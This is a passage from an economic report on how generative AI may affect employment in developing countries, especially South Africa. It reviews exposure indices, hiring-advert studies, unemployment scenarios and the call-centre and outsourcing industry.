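This evidence is indirect, because the surveys mostly asked about internet access at home or for personal use. An employer can replace a clerk who has no connection at home. That depends on whether the office keeps its records in digital form, and a worker's own access is only a rough sign of this. Either way, the finding is not very reassuring for South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, because most workers in automatable jobs in such countries are online.

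Gmyrek and colleagues also argue that standard indices overstate exposure in poorer countries, because the same job title can involve different work. An office manager in a poorer country, for example, might spend less of the day on spreadsheets and reports than one in a rich country, and more on paper forms and errands. They used skills surveys from 46 countries to measure how often people read, solve problems, use computers and do physical work. In richer countries, more exposed occupations generally involve more analytical work, except at the very top of the exposure scale, where clerks are. In middle-income countries, analytical work rises much less with exposure. After Gmyrek and colleagues adjusted for these differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the exposure ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose.

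The adjustment is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain. The surveys in developing countries date from 2012 to 2016 and covered only towns and cities. Many people there did not answer some of the task questions, so the researchers predicted their analytical work from their computer use. Lower scores for analytical work therefore partly reflect lower computer use a decade ago, and offices have changed since then. However, an earlier study found that the predicted scores closely matched people's direct answers.

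A small share of jobs can matter a lot to a poor country if those jobs are among its best. In Kenya, finance, professional services, and information and communication technology accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of economic growth between 2006 and 2019, according to the World Bank. Gmyrek and colleagues fear a "white-collar bypass", in which poorer countries never develop the office jobs that brought many women and young people into decent work elsewhere.

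### Who holds the exposed jobs

Education predicts exposure better than nationality does. In low-income countries, 32.5% of graduates have exposed jobs, compared with 37.7% in high-income countries, a much smaller gap than among all workers. Women are more exposed to automation than men because more of them do clerical work. Gmyrek and colleagues find that about 10% of employed women in upper-middle-income countries have jobs open to automation, compared with 6% of men. The share is 10.4% among workers aged 16 to 35 and 4.3% among those aged 56 to 65.

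In India, exposure to AI also varies by caste. *The Privilege of Exposure* (Mishra, 2026) matched three exposure indices to a 2025 survey that included about 83,000 employed graduates. Upper-caste graduates were the most exposed on all three. Graduates from the Scheduled Castes, groups once treated as "untouchable", were about a quarter of a standard deviation less exposed than upper-caste graduates in the same district. The gap was about a third of a standard deviation for graduates from the Scheduled Tribes, India's officially listed tribal communities.

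This is partly because many of these graduates never got an office job. Mishra found that 24.6% of Scheduled Caste graduates and 32.0% of Scheduled Tribe graduates worked on farms or in unskilled labour, compared with 12.1% of upper-caste graduates. Upper-caste graduates were also more than twice as likely as Scheduled Caste graduates to be software developers.

Mishra sees exposure among graduates as a sign of privilege because, on two of the indices, more exposed occupations pay up to about 20% more for each standard deviation of exposure. On the ILO index, pay rises with exposure but then falls among the most automatable clerical jobs. AI could therefore widen the caste gap by making well-paid professionals more productive. If it replaces them instead, upper-caste graduates could lose more, at least at first.

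South Africa has a similar divide by race, but a different group holds the most automatable jobs. *Who are the Robots Coming For?* (Bhorat, Hill and colleagues, 2025) covers formal private-sector employees between 2000 and 2019. White workers held 14.5% of all these jobs but 39% of those built mainly around analysis, such as engineering and programming. Women held 39% of all jobs but half of those built around routine mental tasks, such as bookkeeping, data entry and work as a bank teller. People whose highest qualification was matric held 52% of these routine jobs, and people with tertiary education held 16%. The people most at risk of replacement are therefore probably office workers with matric, many of them Black women, rather than graduates in the professions.

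### How high South African unemployment could go

Gmyrek and colleagues did not include South Africa in the 135 countries they studied, so its share of automatable jobs has to be estimated. Their figures for upper-middle-income countries, 10% of women and 6% of men, imply an average of roughly 8%. This is a rough guide because the data cover only about a quarter of employment in those countries and exclude China. Clerks alone hold about 11% of South African jobs, so the true share could be higher, though many clerks deal with customers in person.

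In the third quarter of 2026, 16.8 million people were employed and 8.6 million were unemployed. If 4.5% of jobs were automatable and all of them disappeared, 756,000 people would lose their jobs. If none of them found other work, all of them kept looking, and nothing else changed, the number of unemployed people would rise to about 9.36 million in an unchanged labour force of 25.4 million, a rate of 36.8%.

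| Share of jobs lost | Jobs lost | Unemployment rate if everyone keeps looking | Unemployment rate if everyone stops looking | Working-age people with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33.7% | 33.7% | 40% |
| 4.5% (low- and middle-income average) | 0.76 million | 36.8% | 34.9% | 38% |
| 8% (rough upper-middle-income figure) | 1.34 million | 39.1% | 35.7% | 37% |
| 14.2% (high-income average) | 2.39 million | 43.3% | 37.4% | 34% |

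The rates come from rounded totals, so they could be off by about 0.2 percentage points. If 2.39 million people lost their jobs and stopped looking for work, the official unemployment rate would rise by less than four percentage points, even though one in seven jobs would be gone.

If 10.4% of employed South Africans aged 15 to 34 lost their jobs and kept looking for work, youth unemployment would rise from 47.3% to about 53%.

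These rates are upper limits under the stated assumptions, not forecasts. Some exposed jobs will survive because they include tasks AI cannot do, because customers want a person, or because a clerk costs less than the software and the staff to check it. Some people who lose their jobs will find others, and cheaper services may create new jobs. Another reason for caution is that the number of jobs built around routine mental tasks grew between 2000 and 2019 in Bhorat and colleagues' data, even though office software could already do many of those tasks.

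The assumptions also leave out some possible losses. One worker with AI may do what two did before, so a firm could cut jobs classified as ones AI could assist. Local shops could also cut jobs because of the fall in household spending that Ortiz describes.

The speed of the losses matters too. Spread over ten years, the loss of 8% of jobs would be about 134,000 a year. South African employment often changes by nearly as much in a single quarter, so AI could do a lot of damage before it became obvious in the national totals. (The effects that researchers have measured so far come mostly from studies of hiring.)

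### How many firms use AI

In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States.

| Share of firms using | Six developing countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, all firms | 20% | 34% |
| Agents or automated workflows, all firms | 10% | 24% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% |
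| Agents or automated workflows, firms with 20 or more workers | 14% | 42% |

Chatbots usually leave a worker in charge of the task, so agents and automated workflows matter more for job losses. Larger American firms are three times as likely to use them as larger firms in the six developing countries. Most firms in these developing countries have not adopted the tools that could replace whole jobs, which is some evidence against the crisis view, at least for now. But the survey counts firms, and larger firms employ more people and use AI more, so the share of workers whose employer uses agents is probably above 10%.

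Exposure explains only part of the gap in AI use between countries. In April 2025 an internet user in a high-income country was 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, while exposure was three times as high. Within countries, exposure predicts use fairly well. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites evidence from Denmark and Britain that workers in highly exposed occupations use AI substantially more.

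In the World Bank's survey, better-managed firms, exporters and firms with higher output per worker were more likely to use AI. Firms that did not use it mostly blamed lack of knowledge and high costs. These barriers may not last long, because using a chatbot takes little more than a phone. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their records mainly by hand already use some form of AI.

The World Bank did not survey South Africa. The closest substitute is PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), which reports that the share of South African job adverts listing AI skills nearly doubled to 3%. This is weak evidence about adoption because a firm can use AI without mentioning it in adverts, for example by giving existing staff a chatbot or by buying an AI agent and no longer hiring clerks.

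### The World Bank's scenarios for 2035

The World Bank also modelled how exposure to AI and its use could grow. In its moderate scenario, which it considers the most likely, 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed become exposed each year. The share of exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries then reaches 25% by 2035, or just over 30% if these countries also move towards the mix of occupations found in rich ones. In the advanced scenario, AI spreads to routine manual work, with 10% of the remaining occupations becoming exposed each year, and more than half of all jobs become exposed. This would require breakthroughs in robotics and would remove much of the protection that farming and manual work now give poorer countries.

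The World Bank based its projections of AI use on the share of people using ChatGPT in 2025. If AI spreads roughly as the internet did, use in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold by 2035, though the gap with rich countries still widens. If these countries are instead on course to catch up by 2055, use rises nearly twentyfold over the same period to 2035. The World Bank concludes that adoption will matter more than technical progress. That may be right, but comparing growth in use with growth in exposure exaggerates the difference, because use starts from a very low level and has much more room to multiply.

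The scenarios also leave out the change that matters most for South African clerks, the shift from AI assisting with their jobs to AI automating them as agents improve. The number of people using ChatGPT is a poor guide to how many banks and insurers will let an agent process claims without a clerk.

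## What studies of hiring and employment have found

A firm can stop advertising for clerks long before it dismisses any, so job adverts should show AI's effects earlier than employment figures do. Most research compares adverts for jobs that AI could largely do with adverts for other jobs, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In rich countries and in South Asia, adverts for replaceable office jobs have declined relative to other adverts. Across low- and middle-income countries as a whole, the gap is much smaller and could be zero. A consultancy has figures for South Africa, but there seems to be no study there that isolates AI's effect.

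### How the comparison works

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose that before ChatGPT a job site carried 1,000 adverts a month for call-centre agents and 1,000 for machine operators, and that two years later it carried 1,100 and 1,450. If call-centre adverts had grown as fast as machine-operator adverts, there would have been 1,450 of them too. The actual number is 24% lower, and economists count that gap as the effect of AI. Call-centre adverts rose in this example, so a reported "fall" can mean slower growth.

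Real studies compare hundreds of occupations at once. The main equation in the World Bank's *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (2025), a study of South Asia, is:

log(adverts) = β × after × exposure + occupation effect + month effect + error

The researchers fit this equation to the number of adverts for each occupation in each month. "After" is 0 until ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The occupation effect removes permanent differences between occupations, such as a job site always carrying more adverts for programmers than for bricklayers. The month effect removes anything that moves all adverts together, such as a recession that hits every occupation equally. β measures how much adverts changed after ChatGPT's release for each extra unit of exposure.

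This method works only if hiring in exposed and unexposed occupations would have followed parallel trends without AI. If something else hurt office hiring more than factory hiring in late 2022, the estimated effect of AI would wrongly include that difference. The method also doesn't measure AI's effect on total employment. If AI made a whole economy richer and raised hiring everywhere, that gain would be included in the month effect instead of the estimated effect of AI.

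### Rich countries and the rest of the world

The broadest study, by Huang and co-authors, used 555 million job adverts from 84 countries between early 2021 and mid-2025, according to *Who Takes the Hit* (2026), a summary from AMRO, an economic research office for East and South-East Asia. They divided occupations into two halves by how easily AI could replace the worker. In high-income countries, adverts for the more replaceable half fell by 5.8% relative to the others, and the gap grew over time. In middle- and low-income countries, the fall was much smaller and not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

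Huang and co-authors adjusted for each occupation's overall exposure to generative AI, so they were in effect comparing jobs that AI affects to a similar degree but replaces to different degrees. They also adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. These adjustments make the study more convincing than a simple comparison of office and manual jobs. *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, by Liu, Wang and Yu, had earlier used much the same design on American job adverts and found a decline in the more replaceable jobs there too.

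AI's effect in South Africa is probably larger than the small average for poorer countries. Huang and co-authors found larger effects in richer countries and, among countries with similar incomes, in those where people use AI more, have more schooling, speak better English and specialise in selling digital services abroad. South Africa is only an upper-middle-income country, but it has an English-speaking call-centre industry with foreign clients.

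The World Bank's 2026 World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the gap between rich and poor countries mainly to low adoption. It also warns that the adverts do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries and that losses could still be concentrated in particular industries. If low adoption explains the gap, losses in poorer countries have been delayed, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly firms there adopt AI.

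### South Asia's replaceable office jobs

The World Bank's South Asia study used 28 million job adverts from August 2020 to February 2025. It scored each occupation for exposure to AI and complementarity with it, then estimated AI's effect at different levels of complementarity.

Monthly job adverts fell by about 20% for the white-collar jobs most exposed to AI and with the least complementarity with it, such as software developers, call-centre agents, accountants and proofreaders. Adverts for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators. Lawyers, teachers, architects and research managers are also highly exposed but have high complementarity, and their adverts followed a similar path to those for less exposed jobs.

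These falls are relative. Adverts for the most exposed jobs without complementarity grew by 41% on average, and adverts for the least exposed grew by 96%. The first group therefore ended up with about 28% fewer adverts than if it had grown as fast as the second. On these figures, South Asian employers were advertising for more programmers and call-centre staff than before.

The losses were concentrated among people with little education or experience. The World Bank found that adverts for jobs requiring only secondary schooling fell by 24% in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure, relative to those at the 25th. Demand for people with degrees did not change. Adverts for entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21% more slowly than those for entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's, but there was no effect on senior jobs.

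This is one of the more worrying results for South Africa, because people whose highest qualification is matric hold about half of the country's routine office jobs. It is also direct evidence for the crisis view's claim about junior hiring.

Business services, which include back-office work, software and IT support, did worst. The number of job adverts there grew 35% more slowly than for other jobs after ChatGPT's release, and advertised wages fell by 8% relative to other jobs. The wage estimate is less reliable because only 16% of the adverts gave a salary.

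The 20% fall in South Asia differs from the insignificant one across all poorer countries partly because Huang and co-authors compared one half of occupations with the other, while the 20% applies to a small group at the extreme. Almost all the South Asian adverts also came from cities, the great majority in India, where a large industry serves foreign clients. But the South Asia study's main equation does not adjust for interest rates, so some of the 20% may not be due to AI.

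### Why 20% and 1.6% can both be right

The World Bank also estimated the effect on 196,202 South Asian firms that had been hiring before ChatGPT appeared. Job adverts fell by only 1.6% at a more exposed firm relative to a less exposed one (again comparing firms a quarter of the way from the top and bottom of the exposure ranking).

The two figures measure different things. The 20% is for particular occupations, and the 1.6% is for everything a firm advertises, including jobs that AI barely affects. Suppose that 12% of one firm's adverts are for highly replaceable jobs, compared with 4% at another firm. If those adverts fall by 20% and nothing else changes, the first firm's total falls by 2.4% and the second's by 0.8%. The difference is 1.6 percentage points. (The 12% and 4% are invented, but they show that a large fall in a few occupations can produce a small one across firms.)

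Firms can also hire more workers of other kinds, which would shrink the firm-level effect further. The 1.6% figure is therefore a better guide to overall hiring than the 20% figure, which better reflects the prospects of someone who wants to work in a call centre.

The effect was larger at the South Asian branches of foreign multinationals and smaller at local firms without foreign customers. The World Bank suggests that multinationals can more easily move automated tasks between countries, and that local firms may have been slower to adopt AI. Either way, South Africa's foreign-owned service centres would be a sensible place to look for early losses, which a survey of typical local employers could easily miss.

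### China

A study of Chinese job adverts from 2018 to 2024 also found that generative AI had displaced workers, though the World Bank's description of it does not give the size of the effect. The effect was strongest for entry-level jobs, well-paid jobs and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. Both studies found displacement in entry-level jobs, but demand for graduates held up in South Asia. A degree may therefore not protect South Africans from AI as well as it has protected them from unemployment in general.

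*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Ji and colleagues, which examined whether the skills listed in Chinese job adverts changed abruptly when ChatGPT appeared. That was very early to look for an effect. ChatGPT's release is also a less obvious dividing line in China than elsewhere, because OpenAI does not offer the service there and Chinese firms mostly use domestic models that arrived later.

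Some of the evidence that AI can reduce office hiring in a middle-income country predates generative AI. The World Bank cites a study by Copestake and colleagues of Indian services between 2010 and 2019, which found that growing demand for AI skills had reduced adverts and wage offers for other jobs, particularly in skilled analytical work.

### South Africa and other regions without a direct study

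The closest South African equivalent comes from PwC, a consultancy that advises companies on adopting AI. It divided occupations into four groups by exposure to AI and counted online job adverts for each. Adverts in all four groups peaked in 2023 and then declined. By 2025, both the most and the least exposed groups had about 70% as many adverts as in 2021. PwC attributes the decline mainly to the wider economy rather than to AI.

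| Exposure to AI | Adverts in 2024 | Adverts in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter of occupations | 524,000 | 314,000 | −40% |
| Second quarter | 201,000 | 131,000 | −35% |
| Third quarter | 67,000 | 47,000 | −30% |
| Lowest quarter | 43,000 | 28,000 | −35% |

The latest year's figures look a little less reassuring than PwC's summary. Job adverts for the most exposed occupations fell by 40%, compared with 34% for the other three groups together. The most exposed group therefore had about 10% fewer adverts than if it had followed the others. This gap could be an early effect of AI, but it covers only one year, comes without a margin of error, and is not adjusted for industry or interest rates. South African employment did not fall nearly this much, so the number of job sites in the data may also have changed.

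PwC also claims that South African firms are using AI for growth rather than displacement, citing a 4.2% rise in adverts for people who use AI and an 8.3% fall in adverts for AI developers. These figures do not establish this, because they cover only adverts that mention AI skills, about 16,000 of the 520,000 in 2025, and cannot include clerical jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

*Technology, Automation, and Employment in South Africa* (Nkwenkwe and Khumalo, 2026) reviewed existing studies and reports on automation in general. It found efficiency gains and limited job growth at some firms, along with risks of displacement, closer control by managers and greater inequality. It did not estimate how many jobs generative AI had removed or added.

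No study that isolates generative AI's effect on employment has surfaced for North Africa, Latin America or southern Europe either, though one may exist. The Latin American evidence reviewed in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* consists of exposure estimates. *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (2025) reports on an online survey of how workers and employers in Brazil expected AI to affect a list of professions. Their opinions may be well informed, but they don't measure changes in employment.

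### Signs of new jobs

AI has also created some demand for workers. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the share of South Asian job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 2.9% to 6.5%, according to the World Bank, and these jobs paid about 28% more than comparable ones. But in the first half of 2025, the share of adverts asking for AI skills was more than five times as high in high-income countries as in middle-income ones. Software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of AI jobs in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and few people who would have answered phones or entered data would qualify for these jobs. Many of the adverts are probably for existing kinds of work with AI skills added as a requirement.

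Another hopeful finding, from World Bank data, is that the industries most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries, while the least exposed lost share. But the data cover changes over ten years and end in 2023 at the latest, so ChatGPT existed for little more than the final year. The change probably reflects people leaving farms for shops and offices, which began much earlier, so it is little evidence of generative AI's effects.

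In the World Bank's survey of six developing countries and the United States, firms generally expected AI to have a positive effect on their employment over the next three years. Managers know their own plans, but they may not know how good AI will be by then or whether their customers will buy more.

### National unemployment rates

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used data from 133 countries between 2010 and 2024 to test whether unemployment had risen more after 2022 in countries with more jobs exposed to AI. To separate the effect of AI from other differences between countries, they relied on an index of how ready each government was to adopt AI. They found a small increase in unemployment that was not statistically significant.

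The result is too imprecise to be reassuring. The 95% confidence interval for one unit of exposure runs from a fall of 0.90 percentage points in unemployment to a rise of 2.64. One unit is about three times the standard deviation between countries. For a difference of one standard deviation, the interval runs from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of almost 0.9. The study could therefore miss a rise of about 0.9 points, which in South Africa would mean about 230,000 more unemployed people.

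Paul and colleagues found that unemployment fell in more exposed countries after 2018, by 1.82 percentage points per unit of exposure. They suggest that older forms of AI did more to help workers than to replace them. However, their checks show that unemployment in these countries was already following a different trend before 2018, so AI may have contributed little to the fall. They conclude that the short-run effects of generative AI are not yet detectable in national unemployment rates.

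### The dispute in rich countries

American researchers have much better data, mainly payroll records, but still disagree. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) surveys the dispute. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find a 19% employment gap between Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs and their peers in less exposed ones. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Tucker finds a 12.4% decline among those aged 22 to 24, and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI, which is evidence that AI is not the main cause. Young workers in the same kinds of job also lost ground around the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

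Most other studies of exposed occupations find no clear decline in employment, but Meng and Chen show that this rules out surprisingly little. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans used generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. Meng and Chen tested whether employers could have turned all of the saved time into lower employment. In their main comparison, full conversion would give a response of 0.36 on their scale, and the data are compatible with anything up to 0.39. Employers may therefore have cut no jobs, or they may have cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved. Even cuts of that size would have totaled only about 2% of employment, because people were using AI so little.

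### What job adverts miss

Job adverts are an imperfect measure of employment because one advert can lead to twenty hires or none. The number of adverts also depends on how often people leave their jobs, since most new hires replace someone. When workers become nervous and stay in their jobs, adverts fall even though employment has not changed. This may have affected technology firms after 2022, so a 20% fall in adverts does not necessarily mean a 20% fall in jobs.

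Online job adverts are also very unrepresentative of work in poorer countries. The World Bank compared the occupations in its South Asian adverts with those in labour force surveys.

| Occupation | Share of online adverts | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 22.0% | 2.6% |
| Professionals | 51.5% | 5.7% |
| Technicians | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Clerks | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Service and sales workers | 3.4% | 14.5% |
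| Farm, forestry and fishery workers | 0.1% | 36.3% |
| Craft workers, machine operators and labourers | 2.5% | 35.0% |

Managers, professionals and technicians account for 89% of the adverts but only 12% of employment. Office jobs are the most likely to show an effect, so this imbalance is less serious than the problem with the comparison group. The study measured the fall in call-centre hiring against the hiring of machine operators, who appear in only 0.7% of adverts. Most factories probably recruit at the gate or through their workers' relatives, and the few that advertise online may be unusually modern and fast-growing. If so, the comparison exaggerates the fall in call-centre hiring.

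The studies miss almost all informal hiring because shopkeepers and builders rarely post adverts online. They therefore don't show whether people who failed to get office jobs found informal work instead. For the same reason, the 20% figure should not be applied to the whole labour market. Only about 7% of South Asian jobs are highly exposed to AI and have low complementarity with it. If hiring for those jobs fell by 20% and turnover were similar across all jobs, total hiring would fall by about 1.4%.

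Counting adverts by occupation also misses changes within a job. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* analysed 9.4 million American adverts from January 2021 to June 2025. Their average exposure to AI rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023, 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer of the exposed kinds of job, 39% from firms changing the tasks within the same kinds of job, and the rest from both happening together. Both kinds of change mattered for junior jobs. For example, a bank might advertise as many junior posts as before but remove the simple tasks that a school-leaver could have done on the first day, and an advert count would show no change.

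PwC reports that the South African occupations most exposed to AI gained an average of 66 newly requested skills between 2021 and 2025, far more than the least exposed. But its method inflates the difference, because it counts a skill as new once more than ten adverts mention it, and the most exposed group has eleven times as many adverts as the least exposed.

### Interest rates, the technology slump and the age of the data

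ChatGPT's effect on hiring is hard to separate from that of the downturn in the technology industry. Central banks had raised interest rates sharply during 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were starting to cut back when ChatGPT was released. Software developers are highly exposed to AI, but adverts for their jobs would have fallen in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Indian software firms depend on American clients, so the slump would have reached them too.

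The timing of the South Asian fall makes this a serious worry. The World Bank reports that adverts for jobs more exposed to AI declined immediately after ChatGPT's release. In early 2023 the chatbot made frequent mistakes and firms had few ways to connect it to their own systems, so it seems unlikely that many reorganised their hiring around it within months. Some may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but the technology slump explains an immediate drop at least as well.

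Adverts for lawyers and teachers held steady, which points more towards AI, since those jobs are just as exposed to it but harder to replace. This evidence is not decisive, because schools and law firms also depend less on cheap credit and technology spending than software companies do. The 5.8% fall in rich countries is better evidence, because Huang and co-authors adjusted for interest rates and the effect they found grew over time, as one would expect if firms were gradually learning to use AI. Some of the South Asian fall is probably due to AI as well, but the true effect could be much smaller than 20%.

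Nearly all of these studies rely on old data, which probably biases their results in the opposite direction. The South Asian job adverts end in February 2025, Huang and co-authors' adverts in mid-2025, and Paul and colleagues' unemployment data in 2024. The studies mostly measure how firms responded to chatbots, because capable AI agents had barely begun to spread. A small effect up to mid-2025 is therefore only weak evidence that the effect is still small at the end of 2026.

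### Why a hiring freeze is hard to see

If the pattern in South Asia holds elsewhere, much of AI's early displacement will come through reduced hiring, which does not show up in counts of retrenchment notices. Meng and Chen review American research that also found slower hiring, both of young workers across industries and of junior workers within firms.

Official statistics could take years to show AI's effect on employment. South Africa had 1.79 million clerks in the second quarter of 2026. If 15% left each year and employers stopped replacing one in five of them because of AI, there would be about 54,000 fewer clerks after a year, a fall of 3%. That loss would be too small to detect, because the margin of error on Stats SA's latest annual change in clerical employment was about 138,000 either way. The loss would reach about 106,000 after two years and 156,000 after three, when it might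 be large enough to detect. Economists would then have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy.

Payroll tax records could reveal a hiring freeze sooner, because they show when each formal employee starts work and don't depend on job sites or household surveys. Researchers could use them to compare new hires aged 18 to 24 in industries more and less exposed to AI, before and after firms began using AI agents. That would be a much better test for South Africa than any of the evidence now available.

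## Call centres, software outsourcing and online freelancing

A hiring freeze could take years to show up in South Africa's official statistics, but outsourcing firms and their trade bodies publish job figures much more often. Most of these figures are still rising, including those for South African call centres, Philippine outsourcing firms and India's largest software exporters. Worldwide, though, call-centre employment has been falling for two years, and some freelancers in Bangladesh say AI has lowered the prices they can charge.

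### How a client's AI can cut jobs abroad

A foreign client can reduce jobs at a call centre without ending its contract. If a British bank's AI assistant resolves half of its customers' questions, the bank's call centre in Durban receives fewer calls, and the bank can buy fewer hours of work when it renews the contract.

AI assistants can take over such work quickly. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, the equivalent of 700 full-time employees (Ahmed, 2026, *A Key Moment for a Growing Sector*). That is more than 150 conversations per employee per working day, so most of them must have been very simple. In 2025 Klarna's chief executive admitted that too much focus on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company started hiring people again.

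About 60% of the South Africans in this trade serve British clients, and the United States is the next largest market (Mzekandaba, 2026, *GBS sector stands firm amid jobs crunch, AI wave*). These jobs therefore depend more on how British and American companies use AI than on how South African ones do. In the World Bank's survey, larger American firms were well ahead of those in developing countries in using AI agents.

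Foreign companies also run many of the call centres. They own most of those in the Philippines, according to a World Bank case study described in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). The French operator TP, formerly Teleperformance, aims to save €150–170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. This year TP also pledged R145 million to its South African centres, which should support 2,600 jobs, though the same managers could later automate those jobs.

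AI already seems to be cheaper than a call-centre agent in a poorer country, though not hugely. Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India*, collected prices from industry guides. An Indian agent costs 8–20 rupees a minute, including the office, managers and idle time, while a managed voice AI service costs 4–9 rupees. They say the agent costs four to five times as much, but at the midpoints of their ranges the difference is only about twofold. Several of the prices come from companies that sell voice AI or outsourcing.

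The gap could close again. Ravindran and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved query by 2030, as data centres become more expensive and AI companies stop subsidising their prices. At the Indian rates above, a six-minute call with a person costs about $0.55 to $1.40.

### Why cheaper service could mean more jobs

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is making call centres grow. He calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If each call costs less, companies may serve more customers and open more phone lines. Slok points out that Philippine call-centre employment rose every year from 2016 to 2025, nearly doubling to 2 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *The AI boom hasn’t stopped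 U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). Unemployment in the Philippines and India has also fallen since 2021.

The unemployment figures are weak evidence because outsourcing accounts for only about 3.7% of Philippine jobs. If one in ten outsourcing workers became unemployed, the national rate would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. The comparison also starts during the pandemic and leaves out people who move into informal work. The growth in call-centre jobs is better evidence, but most of that growth came before firms had useful AI.

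Whether Slok is right depends on how strongly demand responds to price. In *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites a study in which an AI assistant helped customer-support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour. A centre with that gain needs 15% more queries to keep all its staff busy. If wages were its only cost and it passed on the whole saving, its price per query would fall by about 13%, so demand would have to grow by a slightly larger percentage than the price fell.

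When calls become cheaper to answer, a bank might reopen a phone line it had closed, or send abroad work that its staff at home used to do, even though its customers won't ring more often.

Translation could also help. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, points to a study of an early AI tool that translated eBay listings and raised exports by 17.5%. She thinks AI could now make labour easier to trade across borders in the same way. A call centre in Manila might serve customers in Japan or Germany. This could hurt South Africa as well as help it, because fluent English would no longer give its agents much of an advantage.

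Low pay may be the main reason offshore jobs are still growing. The average American call-centre worker earns about $2,866 a month, while Filipino workers earn between $243 and $1,948. South African customer-service agents earned R5,825 to R7,900, or roughly $325 to $440, in a 2024 salary survey quoted in Harambee's *Transformative Impact* (2026). A company saves most by automating the work of its higher-paid staff at home. The American software company Salesforce, for example, said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 customer-service jobs. Companies may also send some of the remaining work to countries with lower wages.

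If so, the growth in offshore jobs could be temporary. Once companies have automated or moved most of the expensive jobs, they will automate the cheaper ones next, provided AI still costs less than a human agent. The World Bank warns of "premature deprofessionalization", in which white-collar work stops growing as a share of jobs in poorer countries before they become rich.

### South Africa's record year and its 500,000 target

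South Africa added 26,346 jobs serving foreign clients in the 2025/26 financial year, according to the trade body Business Process Enabling South Africa (BPESA). That was its best result since 2018, and young people took about nine in ten of those jobs. Harambee's *Can the GBS Sector Generate Decent Work in SA* (2026) gives a figure of 20,518 new jobs for 2024. Cape Town is the centre of the industry, with more than 100,000 workers, about 70,000 of whom serve clients abroad.

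So far, this is evidence against the crisis view, but the number of new jobs is small compared with the country's unemployment. If the industry added 26,346 jobs every year and lost none, it would take more than three centuries to employ the 8.6 million people now looking for work.

In 2022 the government and industry adopted a plan to create 500,000 "cumulative" jobs serving foreign clients by 2030, according to BPESA's *South Africa unveils GBS Skills Strategy 2025–2030* (2025). "Cumulative" probably means the total counts every job created, even those later lost.

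Even without any effect from AI, South Africa will probably miss its target of 500,000 jobs by the end of 2030. About 65,000 South Africans served foreign clients in 2020, according to McKinsey's *Driving economic recovery in South Africa's BPO industry*. If we generously assume that the target counts all of them and that every year since has matched the 2025/26 record for new jobs, the total would have reached about 223,000 by March 2026. Reaching the target would then require about 58,000 new jobs a year, more than twice the record.

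### Harambee and Bridgespan's scenarios for 2035

Harambee Youth Employment Accelerator, a South African organisation that helps young people into work, studied AI's effect on outsourcing and tourism with Bridgespan, a non-profit consultancy. Staff from both organisations described two scenarios in *AI won’t kill SA’s entry-levels jobs* (Business Day, 2026).

In the better scenario for South Africa, government and business prepare together, firms redesign jobs so that people work alongside AI, and foreign demand grows. Outsourcing employs more than 500,000 people by 2035. In the worse scenario, firms use AI mainly to cut labour costs, entry-level work shrinks, and the country loses business to others that invested more in AI. Outsourcing then has only 250,000 to 290,000 jobs.

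The better scenario still falls well short of the official plan. It is set five years later and appears to include workers who serve South African customers, whereas the plan counts only those who serve foreign ones. The worse scenario, with 250,000 to 290,000 jobs, would leave South Africa with fewer than it has now, unless centres serving local customers have shrunk a lot. McKinsey put the whole industry at over 270,000 workers in 2020, and the part serving foreign customers has grown by tens of thousands since.

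Outsourcing is far more sensitive to AI than tourism in these scenarios. Tourism has over 1.28 million jobs in 2030 in the better case and just under 1.19 million in the worse one, a difference of about 8%. Outsourcing has nearly twice as many jobs in the better case as in the worse one.

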